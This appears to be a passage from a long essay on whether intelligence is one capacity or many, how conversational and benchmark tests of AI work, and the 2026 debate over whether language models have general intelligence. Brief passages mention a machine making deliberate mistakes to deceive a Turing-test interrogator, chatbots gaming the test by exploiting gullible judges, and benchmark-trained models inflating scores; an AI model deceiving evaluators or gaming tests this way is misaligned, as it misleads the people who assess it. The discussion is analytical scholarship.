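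Interventions would be more informative than further correlations. If g is a cause, raising it should improve scores on all tests, roughly in proportion to their g loadings. Under mutualism, improving one process during childhood should gradually improve others. Under process overlap theory, improving verbal processes should raise scores mainly on verbal tests, while improving executive processes should raise scores on many kinds of test.

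### Capacities that fail separately

Brain damage can reveal divisions within one mind, in addition to the differences among people that correlations describe. A dissociation is a case in which one capacity fails and another survives. In 1953 a surgeon removed tissue from both temporal lobes of Henry Molaison, long known as patient H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of new facts and events, but he still scored in the normal range on intelligence tests and could follow a conversation and repeat a short string of digits.

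A single dissociation like this doesn't establish two capacities, because the failed task may need more of the same resource. Suppose task A needs 50 units of a resource and task B needs 70 units of the same resource. A patient left with 60 units will pass A and fail B, although only one capacity is involved. A double dissociation adds a patient who passes B and fails A. No amount of the shared resource would produce that result, so differing demands on one resource can't explain both patients.

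In 1969, the neuropsychologists Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient, K.F., whose impairment was nearly the opposite of Molaison's. K.F. could reliably repeat only one or two spoken digits, but he learned new material and remembered it later. Together, the two cases are good evidence that holding a few items in mind and forming lasting memories depend on at least partly different mechanisms. Researchers use the same logic to ask whether thought can survive the loss of language.

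Dissociations and the positive manifold are compatible. Grip strength and leg strength can correlate across a population because health and exercise affect both, even though an injury can ruin one and spare the other. Likewise, mental capacities could correlate across people because of shared genes, schooling or the way capacities help each other develop in childhood, even if they depend on separable parts of the adult brain. Dissociations do rule out a mind in which one undivided ability is responsible for all intelligent performance.

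### Trade-offs and Moravec's paradox

Strength in one capacity may also limit another. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that young children are flexible, fast learners because their minds are changing so quickly, and that for the same reason they aren't great long-term planners. If she is right, no mind could maximize both. But her example compares children with adults, whereas the positive manifold is found among people who take the same tests, usually at similar ages. Among ten-year-olds, the better learners may well be the better planners too.

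Van der Maas and colleagues mention that becoming an expert at chess may leave no time for other specialisations. Their simulations suggest that test scores can still correlate positively when some abilities compete like this, as long as abilities help each other more often than they hinder each other. Trade-offs therefore limit how good a mind can be at everything, but they need not produce negative correlations between people's test scores.

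Moravec's paradox, described by the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988, is that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and the reverse. Computers handled advanced mathematics and chess while robots still struggled to fold laundry. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) attribute this to evolution. Walking feels easy because survival depended on it and evolution honed the skill, whereas survival did not depend on being good at chess.

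A chess program can beat a grandmaster but can't cross a room, and a cat can cross a room but can't play chess. This is something like a double dissociation between two kinds of mind. A test of machines therefore can't assume that tasks have a fixed order of difficulty. A person who succeeds on a hard item can usually manage easier ones, but the same inference may fail for a machine. This contrast compares the systems of a particular period, so it doesn't show that machines must stay bad at physical tasks.

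### When the weights decide the ranking

Two minds with different strengths can still get one score each, but only after someone has decided how much each capacity counts. Suppose system A scores 9 out of 10 on memory and 3 on planning, while system B scores 6 on both. Let memory have a weight of w and planning the remaining 1 − w. Then

A's score = 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w

B's score = 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

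| Weight on memory | A (9, 3) | B (6, 6) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 6 | B |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 7.2 | 6 | A |

A ranks higher whenever memory counts for more than half. Equal weights aren't neutral, because the ranking they produce depends on the units of each test. If the memory test were scored out of 20 and both systems' results doubled, A would have 18 and 3, B would have 12 and 6, and the averages would be 10.5 and 9. A would rank higher, although neither system had changed. Converting scores to standard deviations removes this problem but requires a comparison group, and a different group could give different units. Weights from the first principal component also depend on the group.

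A system that scored 9 on memory and 7 on planning would beat B under any positive weights, because it is better at both. If ten tests were uncorrelated, one of two randomly chosen people would be better at all ten in only 1 case out of 512, or about 0.2 per cent. Positive correlations make this more common. If ten tests all correlate at 0.5, then in Spearman's model half the variance of each comes from a general factor and half is specific to that test. The gap between two people on any test is then a general gap plus a specific gap, and all eleven gaps (one general, ten specific) have the same bell-shaped distribution. The first person wins every test when the general gap in their favour is larger than each of the ten specific gaps in the second person's favour, which has a probability of 1/11. The second person has the same chance, so one of the two wins every test in 2 cases out of 11,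 or 18 per cent.

So even with a strong positive manifold, the ranking of about four pairs in five would depend on the weights. This is probably the strongest argument for the bundle view, because it applies whether or not g is a cause. A defender of the scalar view can answer that some weights are better than others, such as those that best predict job performance. But these weights rank people for a particular purpose, and an employer may need different weights for hiring air-traffic controllers than for hiring translators. Kovacs and Conway recommend a profile of a person's strengths and weaknesses over a single IQ score, especially when the scores differ widely.

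### The dispute over whether any intelligence is general

Some researchers go beyond separability and deny that general intelligence exists. Gopnik says that there is no such thing, "artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, made a similar claim on a podcast in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun thinks people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. His main example was chess. He said "we suck" at it because people lack the memory to search through many possible moves.

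Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people reason circularly when they call their own intelligence general, because they judge the range of their abilities by human standards. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, is poor compared with ordinary chess software. They also cite Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning or optimisation method works best for every problem. They conclude that, with finite energy, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat one that spreads itself over all of them.

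Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but considered a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He counted human brains and current AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines, which are abstract computers with unlimited memory. He found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, let alone modern science and the 747. Tredoux makes a similar point about algebraic topology, which people can do although evolution never selected for it.

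Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They argue that even if brains are approximate Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Hassabis's condition is too weak a threshold, and the opposing argument's is too strict. Even an old home computer could run any learning program if it had unlimited memory and time, so his condition excludes very little unless it also limits how much data and time the learning may take. With those limits, it becomes a test of efficiency. The opposing argument relies on the no-free-lunch theorem, which gives equal weight to all possible problems, including the vast majority that have no pattern to learn. Failing at those is hardly a defect. On problems with some regularity, one learner can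 do better than another on average. Specialisation also loses some of its advantage when skills support each other, as they do in the mutualism model.

The remaining disagreement is about how wide a range of abilities deserves the word "general". Hassabis is right that people can learn far more than evolution prepared them for, which distinguishes them from a chess program, but LeCun is also right that this range has limits people easily overlook. Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the word "general" and aim for systems that quickly learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and that also fill gaps in human ability. They would measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. But someone still has to decide which tasks are important, and if two systems adapt quickly to different tasks, their ranking could depend on which tasks are chosen.

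## The case for conversation as a test of general intelligence

### Turing's reasons for typed questions

If intelligence consists of many capacities, a good test has to reach many of them. Turing thought typed questions and answers were suitable for introducing "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His three short sample questions, which need no special equipment, ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the next move in a chess endgame. The imagined player declines to write the sonnet. It takes about 30 seconds to give 105,621 as the sum, which is 100 too low, and finds checkmate after 15 seconds.

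Typing also keeps physical abilities out of the comparison. Turing did not want to mark a machine down for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) traces this idea to a 1948 report in which Turing rejected building a complete artificial human as too slow and impractical, and proposed a "brain" with, at most, organs for sight, speech and hearing. The separation may be less complete than he hoped. *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) argues that typed questions can indirectly detect even physical differences between the players.

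The 1948 report also contains an earlier version of the game, played with chess. A weak player has to work out whether the moves from another room come from a second weak player or from a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a person carries out by hand. Turing said he had tried something like this. Chess suited him because players can send moves as text.

Turing moved from chess to conversation because of his critics, according to Gonçalves (2025) in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*. In 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because it follows fixed rules, and held that a thinking machine would have to master language. René Descartes had already set this standard in the seventeenth century, when he denied that any machine could arrange words to give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it.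 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* infers that Descartes would have accepted Turing's game as a good test of his claim that machines cannot think.

In a 1952 BBC discussion, Turing said that each jury should judge many times and sometimes face a real man, so that its members could not say "It must be a machine" every time without proper consideration. He did not want experts on machines as jurors. Gonçalves explains this with Turing's 1948 remark that people who can explain or predict a thing's behaviour feel little temptation to see intelligence in it. Turing treated success in the game as sufficient but not necessary for intelligence, so a machine that failed might still be able to think.

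### What an unrestricted judge can find out

Any one conversation covers a tiny part of what the judge could have asked about. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this was enough, provided the judge may ask anything. *Can Machines Think?* (Dennett, 2004, reprinted from 1985) compares Turing's game to a quick test for a great city, such as whether a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra and see a Rembrandt on a randomly chosen day. A city that has both will usually have much else, though these two things alone don't make it great. Similarly, a machine that answers well whatever the judge asks must be able to do many other intelligent things. The inference would fail for a small town that bought a Rembrandt to pass the test, so the machine's makers must not know the questions in advance.

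A simple calculation shows how much a short conversation can establish. If a machine can handle a fraction f of all topics and the judge picks n topics at random, the chance that the machine can handle all n is fⁿ.

| Share of topics the machine can handle | Undetected after 10 questions | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 0.0001 per cent | practically 0 |
| 90 per cent | 35 per cent | 12 per cent | 0.003 per cent |
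| 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 82 per cent | 37 per cent |

A judge who asks twenty questions will almost certainly expose a machine that can handle only half of all topics, but will usually miss a gap that affects one topic in a hundred. The judge would need about 300 questions for a 95 per cent chance of finding that gap. The figures in the table are for topics picked at random. Real judges choose their topics, so they do worse than this if they stick to small talk, and better if they can guess where a machine is likely to be weak.

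A judge can learn more from asking a person a few questions than from asking a machine the same ones, because human cognitive abilities tend to correlate with one another (the positive manifold). Someone who gives a subtle reading of a poem will probably also cope with an unfamiliar puzzle, but a judge can't assume the same of a machine. So the bundle view doesn't rule out conversation as a test of intelligence, but it makes the test much longer because each capacity needs its own questions.

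A judge who can ask anything still needs time and some idea of what to look for. Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories, yet a judge who chatted with him for five minutes might have noticed nothing unusual. A judge who took a break and then returned to an earlier topic would have found the impairment quickly.

A remaining worry is that a machine might give good answers without being intelligent. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) describes the disagreement with two comparisons. Critics of the test liken intelligence to a cold, whose symptoms a person can fake because the cause is hidden. Defenders liken it to fluency in Italian. If someone has spoken perfect Italian for an hour, it makes no sense to say that they are only faking fluency.

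Shieber accepts that Block's lookup-table machine is logically possible, so passing the Turing test can't strictly prove intelligence. But he argues that passing can statistically prove a general capacity for sensible conversation, under very weak assumptions about what can physically exist. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If a judge had only ten possible remarks at each turn, a table for 20 turns would need 10²⁰ entries, and one for 80 turns would need about as many entries as there are atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine that keeps passing in long, unpredictable conversations must therefore be doing something other than looking up stored replies. Shieber adds that this defeats only Block's argument, and that some other objection could still succeed.

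### Gonçalves and the thought experiment

Dennett defended an unrestricted test, but actual contests were much more limited and gave the test a bad name. Gonçalves thinks Turing never meant to design a contest. Of the 28 pages in the 1950 paper, only a little over three propose the game. Six explain digital computers and why one can imitate any other, and more than eighteen answer objections and outline how a machine might learn. The rules of the game also change within the paper. In 1995 Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford criticised this as poor experimental design, whereas Gonçalves regards the different versions as replies to particular opponents. Jefferson, for instance, had imagined putting a mechanical turtle next to a real one and expected the real turtle to expose the fake. The woman who tries to help the interrogator in Turing's first version has the same role as the real turtle.

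Gonçalves attributes most of the common criticisms to the influence of the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by giving scripted replies to key words in what people typed. He called the experiment a "striking form of Turing's test", but he was mainly interested in how readily people attribute intelligence to a simple program. From the early 1990s the Loebner Prize rewarded chatbots of the same kind, and PC Therapist won the first three contests. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky publicly urged Hugh Loebner to revoke his "stupid prize". Dennett was more forgiving, writing in his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, 2008) that Turing would not have regretted the contests, because they had led to important observations that nobody anticipated.

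A common complaint, made by the computer scientist Wendy Hall in Communications of the ACM, is that Turing overestimated human intelligence because people are so easy to fool. Gonçalves answers that Turing knew how easily people are fooled. In 1948 Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our state of mind and training as on the thing itself. He wanted a machine's human-like mistakes to come from learning, not special coaching, and in 1951 he called it a "gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it automatically produced an intended structure. Gonçalves concludes that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass, which excludes ELIZA.

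That condition goes further than Turing's paper. In reply to the objection that accurate arithmetic would expose a machine, Turing imagines one "programmed for playing the game" that makes deliberate mistakes to confuse the interrogator. The condition would also call some recent results into question, since experimenters often instruct a language model to play a human persona, which looks a lot like coaching.

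If the game was only a thought experiment, criticising it as a poor benchmark makes no sense, but it also can't show that any particular machine is intelligent. *Turing's Brainchild*, an introduction to the 1950 paper, likens the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which replaces an unreliable judgement with a result that nobody can dispute. Defenders who accept Gonçalves's reading have to give up this advantage.

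Gonçalves's replies defend Turing better than they defend the test. He still sees scientific value in language models now passing it, which he says has led to two discoveries: that models generalise better once data and computing power exceed certain thresholds, and that a machine can master language from patterns of use without hand-written rules. Both are interesting, but researchers could have established either one without a judge mistaking a machine for a person.

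### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary published in Nature in February 2026, includes the conversational test in a broader argument that current large language models already have general intelligence. It starts from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Erika Johnson's account for the researchers' university, they divide this ability into breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong rather than superficial performance within those domains.

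They then list four things that general intelligence does not require. The first is perfection, since even specialists have gaps in their own field. The second is universality, since no person can do every cognitive task, and people cannot control eight arms independently as an octopus can. The third is similarity to the human mind, since the brain is only one possible design. The fourth is superintelligence, the ability to outperform people, since individual humans count as generally intelligent without it.

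The commentary draws on more than the Turing test and sorts its evidence into three tiers. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues think that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is more than anyone asks of a person. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that people judge one another's intelligence from "behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", without looking inside anyone's head, and that the same method should apply to machines.

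They consider the objection that a model trained on words knows nothing about the world the words describe. They reply that having a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A program could meet that requirement in text alone if it could answer enough questions such as whether a stone arch would stand without its keystone. This suits a conversational test well, because a judge can test understanding by asking such questions. The reply will not persuade anyone who thinks a system could answer every such question correctly and still understand nothing.

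Another objection is that general intelligence requires a body. In a recent book, announced in *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, the computer scientist Peter Denning argues that Turing's mistake was to believe intelligence could exist without a body. Chen and colleagues answer that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They conclude that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence.

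The philosopher Daniel Story objected to this answer in a comment on Daily Nous. The commentary defines AGI by what humans can do, but when critics point to human tasks that involve movement, it calls their demand an anthropocentric bias. The alien on the radio might be intelligent without meeting the definition. Another commenter, Will Conner, added that Hawking had a body and acted through it all his life, and that the case for embodiment usually concerns adaptive feedback from an environment.

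If separability were a reason to leave a capacity out, memory would have to go too, since it was separable in Molaison's case. Yet hardly anyone would drop memory from a definition of human-level intelligence. Chen and colleagues can reasonably limit AGI to cognitive tasks, but they would then need a rule for which tasks are cognitive, and that can't be decided by whether an ability can fail on its own.

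Two other replies exclude things that some definitions of intelligence require. One addresses the complaint that children learn from far fewer examples than models do. Chen and colleagues respond that a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good a player as one who needed one. That is true of chess skill, but the faster learner is more intelligent under Chollet's definition, so the reply assumes that only skill matters, not speed of learning. Chen and colleagues also concede that current models do not form independent goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Conner thought this merely restated their position.

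Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected to judging people and machines by a single standard. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not after learning that many people have worked hard to make convincing imitations. Likewise, he argued, the same answers may be good evidence of intelligence in a person but poor evidence in a computer that we know engineers built to produce human-sounding text. His objection is strong for short conversations but becomes weaker as the tests become more varied and novel, because training on human text explains success on familiar questions much better than success on unfamiliar ones.

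Finally, the commentary assumes that humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues call the opposite view coherent but set it aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran considered this assumption the crucial step, and some prominent AI researchers, including LeCun, deny that human intelligence is general. According to the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), the commentary also slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", but the bigger problem is the question itself.

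### The reply from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of mistaking performance on tasks for intelligence. They argue that companies increasingly train models on benchmarks or similar data, so high scores may not carry over to even slightly different situations. In medical tests, for example, models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, yet became unstable after minor changes. A chatbot can also game the Turing test by using conversational tricks and exploiting gullible judges.

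They also argue that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to sort photographs with people from photographs without them, including new ones, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason flexibly. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with human evaluators about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

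Both examples support the critics less than they seem to. A pigeon that can sort photographs would fail almost any other question, as an unrestricted judge would discover. In the study of news sources, researchers found the difference between people and models by looking at their confidence and criteria as well as their final verdicts, all of which are still evidence from behaviour. Judges may need to ask more searching questions, which a conversation allows better than a fixed benchmark does.

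The charge that people have redefined AGI is only partly right. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that others later replaced this with benchmark scores or economic value. The emphasis on new problems fits the 2000s book that made the phrase popular. But Gubrud's earlier definition already referred to industrial work, so economic definitions are not a recent change. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, but that definition ignores the process behind an agent's behaviour, so it gives little support to an argument that behaviour is not enough.

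The two sides agree on many of the facts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that models perform impressively in many domains and that general intelligence would presumably produce strong benchmark results. Chen and colleagues agree that no single test is definitive. Both sides acknowledge that models make confident errors and do not pursue lasting goals of their own, but they disagree about whether such failings count against general intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the commentary's position to functionalism, the theory that something is a mind because of what it does, not what it is made of.

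The critics' best argument is that models are unreliable. If a model solves a problem but fails when somebody rewords it slightly, its score overstates what it can do, even by a functionalist's standard. Models also hallucinate, meaning they present falsehoods as fact. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and biases too. This shows that an intelligent system can make mistakes, but not that models make them as rarely as people do, or in places where a user would expect them.

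The critics' evidence of unreliability describes particular systems and could go out of date with the next model. The critics also cite slow economic gains from AI, including an estimate that automation will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. Such gains depend on how quickly firms change their work as well as on what the models can do, so they are weak evidence about intelligence. Nor do the critics say how reliable a model would have to be to change their minds. Putting the same questions, reworded in the same ways, to people and to the model could set that level.

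## Why language tests favour systems trained on text

Rewording questions can show how reliably a model answers them, but it doesn't widen the range of capacities that typed questions can test. Suppose ten capacities matter equally and a typed test covers six of them. A machine scores 90 per cent on those six and 30 per cent on the other four, while a person scores 70 per cent on all ten. The machine leads by 90 to 70 on the typed test, but the person leads by 70 to 66 over all ten capacities. A test favours a system, in this sense, if it ranks the system higher than a broader test would.

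### From typed questions to a general verdict

Language tests favour systems trained on text because a judge who can only type can only test abilities that can be shown in typed words. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides human cognition into ten components, based on CHC theory, and gives each 10 per cent of a total score. Typed questions work well for general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and much of reasoning. They can't test visual processing, such as noticing what is missing from a picture, or auditory processing, such as keeping a musical beat. Those two components make up a fifth of the total score, and typed questions also miss parts of other components, such as remembering voices. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 4 out of 10 for visual processing.

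Written questions also resemble what a language model learned from. Such a model starts out by learning to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where people post exam papers, worked solutions and puzzles. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) warn that giving a model sentences it met in training, or similar ones, produces highly inflated scores. If a share c of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, while it gets a share a of new questions right, then

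score = c + (1 − c)a

If 30 per cent of a test's questions have leaked into the training data, a model that answers all of those correctly and half of the rest scores 65 per cent. Test-makers can search for exact copies if the developer publishes the data, but text that closely resembles a question is much harder to find.

Gignac and Szodorai tie intelligence to novelty and would call success on familiar tasks achievement or expertise. They set a stricter standard, under which people taking an intelligence test ideally would not even know what kind of questions to expect. People also prepare for tests, but nobody has read most of the past exam papers on the internet, as a system trained on text may have.

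Next, somebody has to put the problem into words, and this does part of the work. Take the question of what might happen if a glass stands half over the edge of a table and a cat is walking towards it. The writer has already separated the glass from its background, judged its position, recognised the cat and left out the curtains. The system receives the two facts that matter, whereas a toddler in the room has to find them. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, use an item of this kind to study physical reasoning. They change a calm lake to ploughed earth and check whether the model switches from reflecting sunlight to absorbing it. The item tests knowledge of surfaces, but the words already say which surface it is. Gignac and Szodorai include perception in their definition of human intelligence, so for them such an item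 skips part of the ability. (Their parallel definition for machines mentions only computational algorithms.)

Written items are also easier to produce and mark than physical tasks. A researcher can type a question and its answer in a few minutes, and a program can mark any number of replies against the key. A test of furniture assembly needs a room, a robot and somebody to inspect the result. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that their broad definition is neither an automatic evaluation nor a dataset, and that people can assess the tasks by hand. Ease of testing is probably a large part of why text dominates benchmarks, although for years the leading models also accepted only text. As a result, an average over twenty benchmarks can look broad even if eighteen of them measure knowledge and written reasoning.

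None of this would matter much if high verbal scores reliably went with high scores on everything else, as they often do in people. Suppose vocabulary and memory correlate at 0.7 among adults. Someone two standard deviations above average on vocabulary would then be expected to be 0.7 × 2, or 1.4, standard deviations above average on memory. Memory still varies among people with the same vocabulary score, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.71 of the standard deviation for all adults. About 95 per cent of people with this vocabulary score will therefore be between 0 and 2.8 standard deviations above average on memory, and only about one in forty will be below average. An employer who knew only the vocabulary score could reasonably expect a good memory.

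We have no grounds for making the same inference about a machine, because the figure of 0.7 comes from people, who share a basic brain plan and a long childhood. A language model has neither, and its developers can add vocabulary without adding any means of storing new memories. The inference can fail even for people. Henry Molaison had severe amnesia, but his intelligence scores would have suggested a normal memory.

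### Measurement invariance

A further condition applies before anyone can compare the vocabulary scores themselves. Measurement invariance means that a test measures the same thing in two populations. Psychologists often write a test score as

score = b + m × capacity + error

Capacity is measured in standard deviations from the human average. The constant b is the expected score of a person with average capacity, and m is the number of points each extra standard deviation adds. Researchers can compare scores between two groups only if b and m are the same in both.

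Suppose a test consists of arithmetic problems written in English, and b is 20 and m is 4 for native speakers. For recent learners of English, m is also 4, but b is only 14 because they misread some of the questions. A learner who scores 18 is one standard deviation above average in arithmetic, because 14 + 4 × 1 = 18. An examiner who uses the native speakers' numbers will wrongly place the same learner half a standard deviation below average. MIT's *Separating logic and language* makes this point in everyday terms when it says that not speaking English natively doesn't show how capable somebody is.

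The error could go the other way for a machine trained on thousands of similar problems. If its b is 28, it will score 28 with average arithmetical capacity, but the native speakers' numbers will place its capacity two standard deviations above average. If m is close to zero because the machine recalls the answers, its score will provide almost no information about its capacity.

Researchers usually check invariance by fitting the same factor model to both groups, then seeing whether the fit gets much worse when b and m are required to be equal across the groups. This needs many test-takers from each population, but there are comparatively few AI models, and many of those are closely related.

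Passing this check would still not justify predicting a machine's memory from its vocabulary. A vocabulary test could measure the same capacity in people and machines even if vocabulary and memory were correlated only in people. The prediction requires invariance for both tests and evidence that the two capacities are correlated among machines.

### Thinking without language

A verbal test would measure thought if language and thought were a single capacity, but the best evidence that they are separate comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language typically caused by a stroke. The neuropsychologist Rosemary Varley and her colleagues studied three men with large left-hemisphere lesions and severe agrammatism, an inability to use grammar. The men could still calculate, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). *Language is primarily a tool for communication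 rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews many such cases. Some people with severe aphasia can plan, reason about causes and work out what somebody else believes.

In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), including Varley and Fedorenko, tested two patients, S.A. and G.S., who understood grammar at or near the level of guessing. They had trouble telling who splashed whom in a sentence about a diver and a dolphin. Either patient would fail a Turing test within a few messages, but both did well on tests of reasoning. In one task, they saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule and apply it to new lists. S.A. solved 19 rules out of 25 and G.S. 39 out of 40, and neither differed significantly from people without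 brain damage. On a test of completing patterns of shapes, they scored 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

The two patients show that an adult can reason well with almost no working grammar. Two cases are too few to estimate how often reasoning survives such damage, and Kean and colleagues note that language loss this profound is rare.

Brain scans of healthy adults mostly support the claim that the brain's language areas play no part in reasoning. These areas responded strongly to sentences but showed no reliable extra response to harder syllogisms or harder patterns of shapes. Discovering number rules did produce a small, statistically reliable response there, less than a quarter as strong as the response to sentences, so the claim is slightly overstated for that task.

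The opposite pattern also occurs, which makes this a double dissociation. Fedorenko and colleagues mention people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder that causes intellectual disability but leaves language close to typical. Mahowald and colleagues add semantic dementia, in which people keep speaking but lose knowledge of the world. They may no longer know that pumpkins are usually orange, even when tested with pictures instead of words.

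Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, think the separation is overstated. They cite studies in which people with aphasia did worse on non-verbal reasoning, or had difficulty seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Deaf children not exposed to a conventional sign language struggle with spatial reasoning and understanding other minds. Adults without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if they live among people who count.

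Kean and colleagues reply that strokes can cross the boundaries between brain areas, so one stroke can damage both language and a neighbouring system for reasoning. This is a good answer for aphasia, because it predicts that some patients will lose both abilities and others only one, whereas if adult reasoning depended on grammar, nobody should perform like G.S. It doesn't cover childhood, since a person might need language to learn to reason and keep the skill after losing language. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that language deprivation harms many aspects of cognition and delays some kinds of reasoning, but point out that deprived children can still learn mathematics and follow chains of causes. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, goes further than Lupyan and colleagues and holds that language creates thoughts. He argues from aesthetic philosophy and linguistic theory,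 and doesn't explain the evidence from patients.

For testing, the evidence from adults matters more. If one capacity can exist without another, a score for the first can mislead about the second, regardless of what helped either to develop.

### Fluency and reasoning in language models

Mahowald and colleagues use evidence from human brains to draw a useful distinction between formal and functional linguistic competence, though that evidence cannot settle how machines work. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities. A speaker needs it to say "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", where the verb must agree with the distant "dogs" and not the nearby "bedroom". Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, general knowledge, social understanding and keeping track of a situation. People usually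 hear both kinds together, so they tend to assume that anyone good at language must be good at thinking. Mahowald and colleagues call this a fallacy and trace its popularity partly to the Turing test.

Language tests favour systems trained on text because such systems can write grammatical sentences even when they do poorly on reasoning tasks. Mahowald and colleagues describe the sentences of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as grammatical, but Han and colleagues found that it did no better than guessing on their reasoning tasks.

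Mahowald and colleagues' original assessment of models is now out of date. They reported that GPT-3 was good at adding two-digit numbers but not three-digit ones, and called functional competence patchy in general. The six models that Han and colleagues tested in 2026 got 85 per cent right on language tasks and 81 per cent on physical reasoning, the weakest of four domains. On those tests, at least, little of the old gap remains. The distinction between formal and functional competence still applies whatever the scores, because it concerns what a question measures.

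Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) also looked for a separation inside the models, in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* They searched for circuits, the smallest parts of a network that can still do a task when everything else is disabled. Across five models and ten tasks, circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks. But the circuits for different formal tasks also overlapped little with one another, so the models had no single language system like the one in the brain. The circuits for formal tasks did perform other formal tasks better than functional ones, which suggests a partial separation.

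Han and colleagues found a clearer one, using 46 tasks and models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They gave each model pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the change in answer. They then replaced the activity of the 0.1 per cent of neurons most important for one task with activity from the alternative problem, and measured how far accuracy fell on the other tasks.

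| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 per cent | under 0.5 per cent |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 per cent | 3.0 per cent |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 per cent | 4.1 per cent |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 per cent | 2.0 per cent |

Disrupting the language neurons caused grammatical errors but largely preserved the reasoning. Disrupting the neurons for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. A judge who relies on fluency would notice the grammatical errors but miss the bad reasoning.

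These results also support language tests. All 46 tasks were in text, so written questions can measure reasoning when the answers require it. Lupyan and colleagues warn that specialised circuits do not prove that a model's other skills are independent of language, because the model acquired those skills by predicting text and often does better when it writes out intermediate steps. Mahowald and colleagues allow that a system trained only on language could in principle acquire much of functional competence. A high score on written reasoning may therefore be genuine but provide little evidence about visual processing or memory.

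### Too easy and too hard

Philosophers and AI researchers objected to conversational tests decades before these models existed. Some thought the tests too easy and others too hard. Both complaints can be right, because such tests can reward one system for sounding human and penalise another for failing to.

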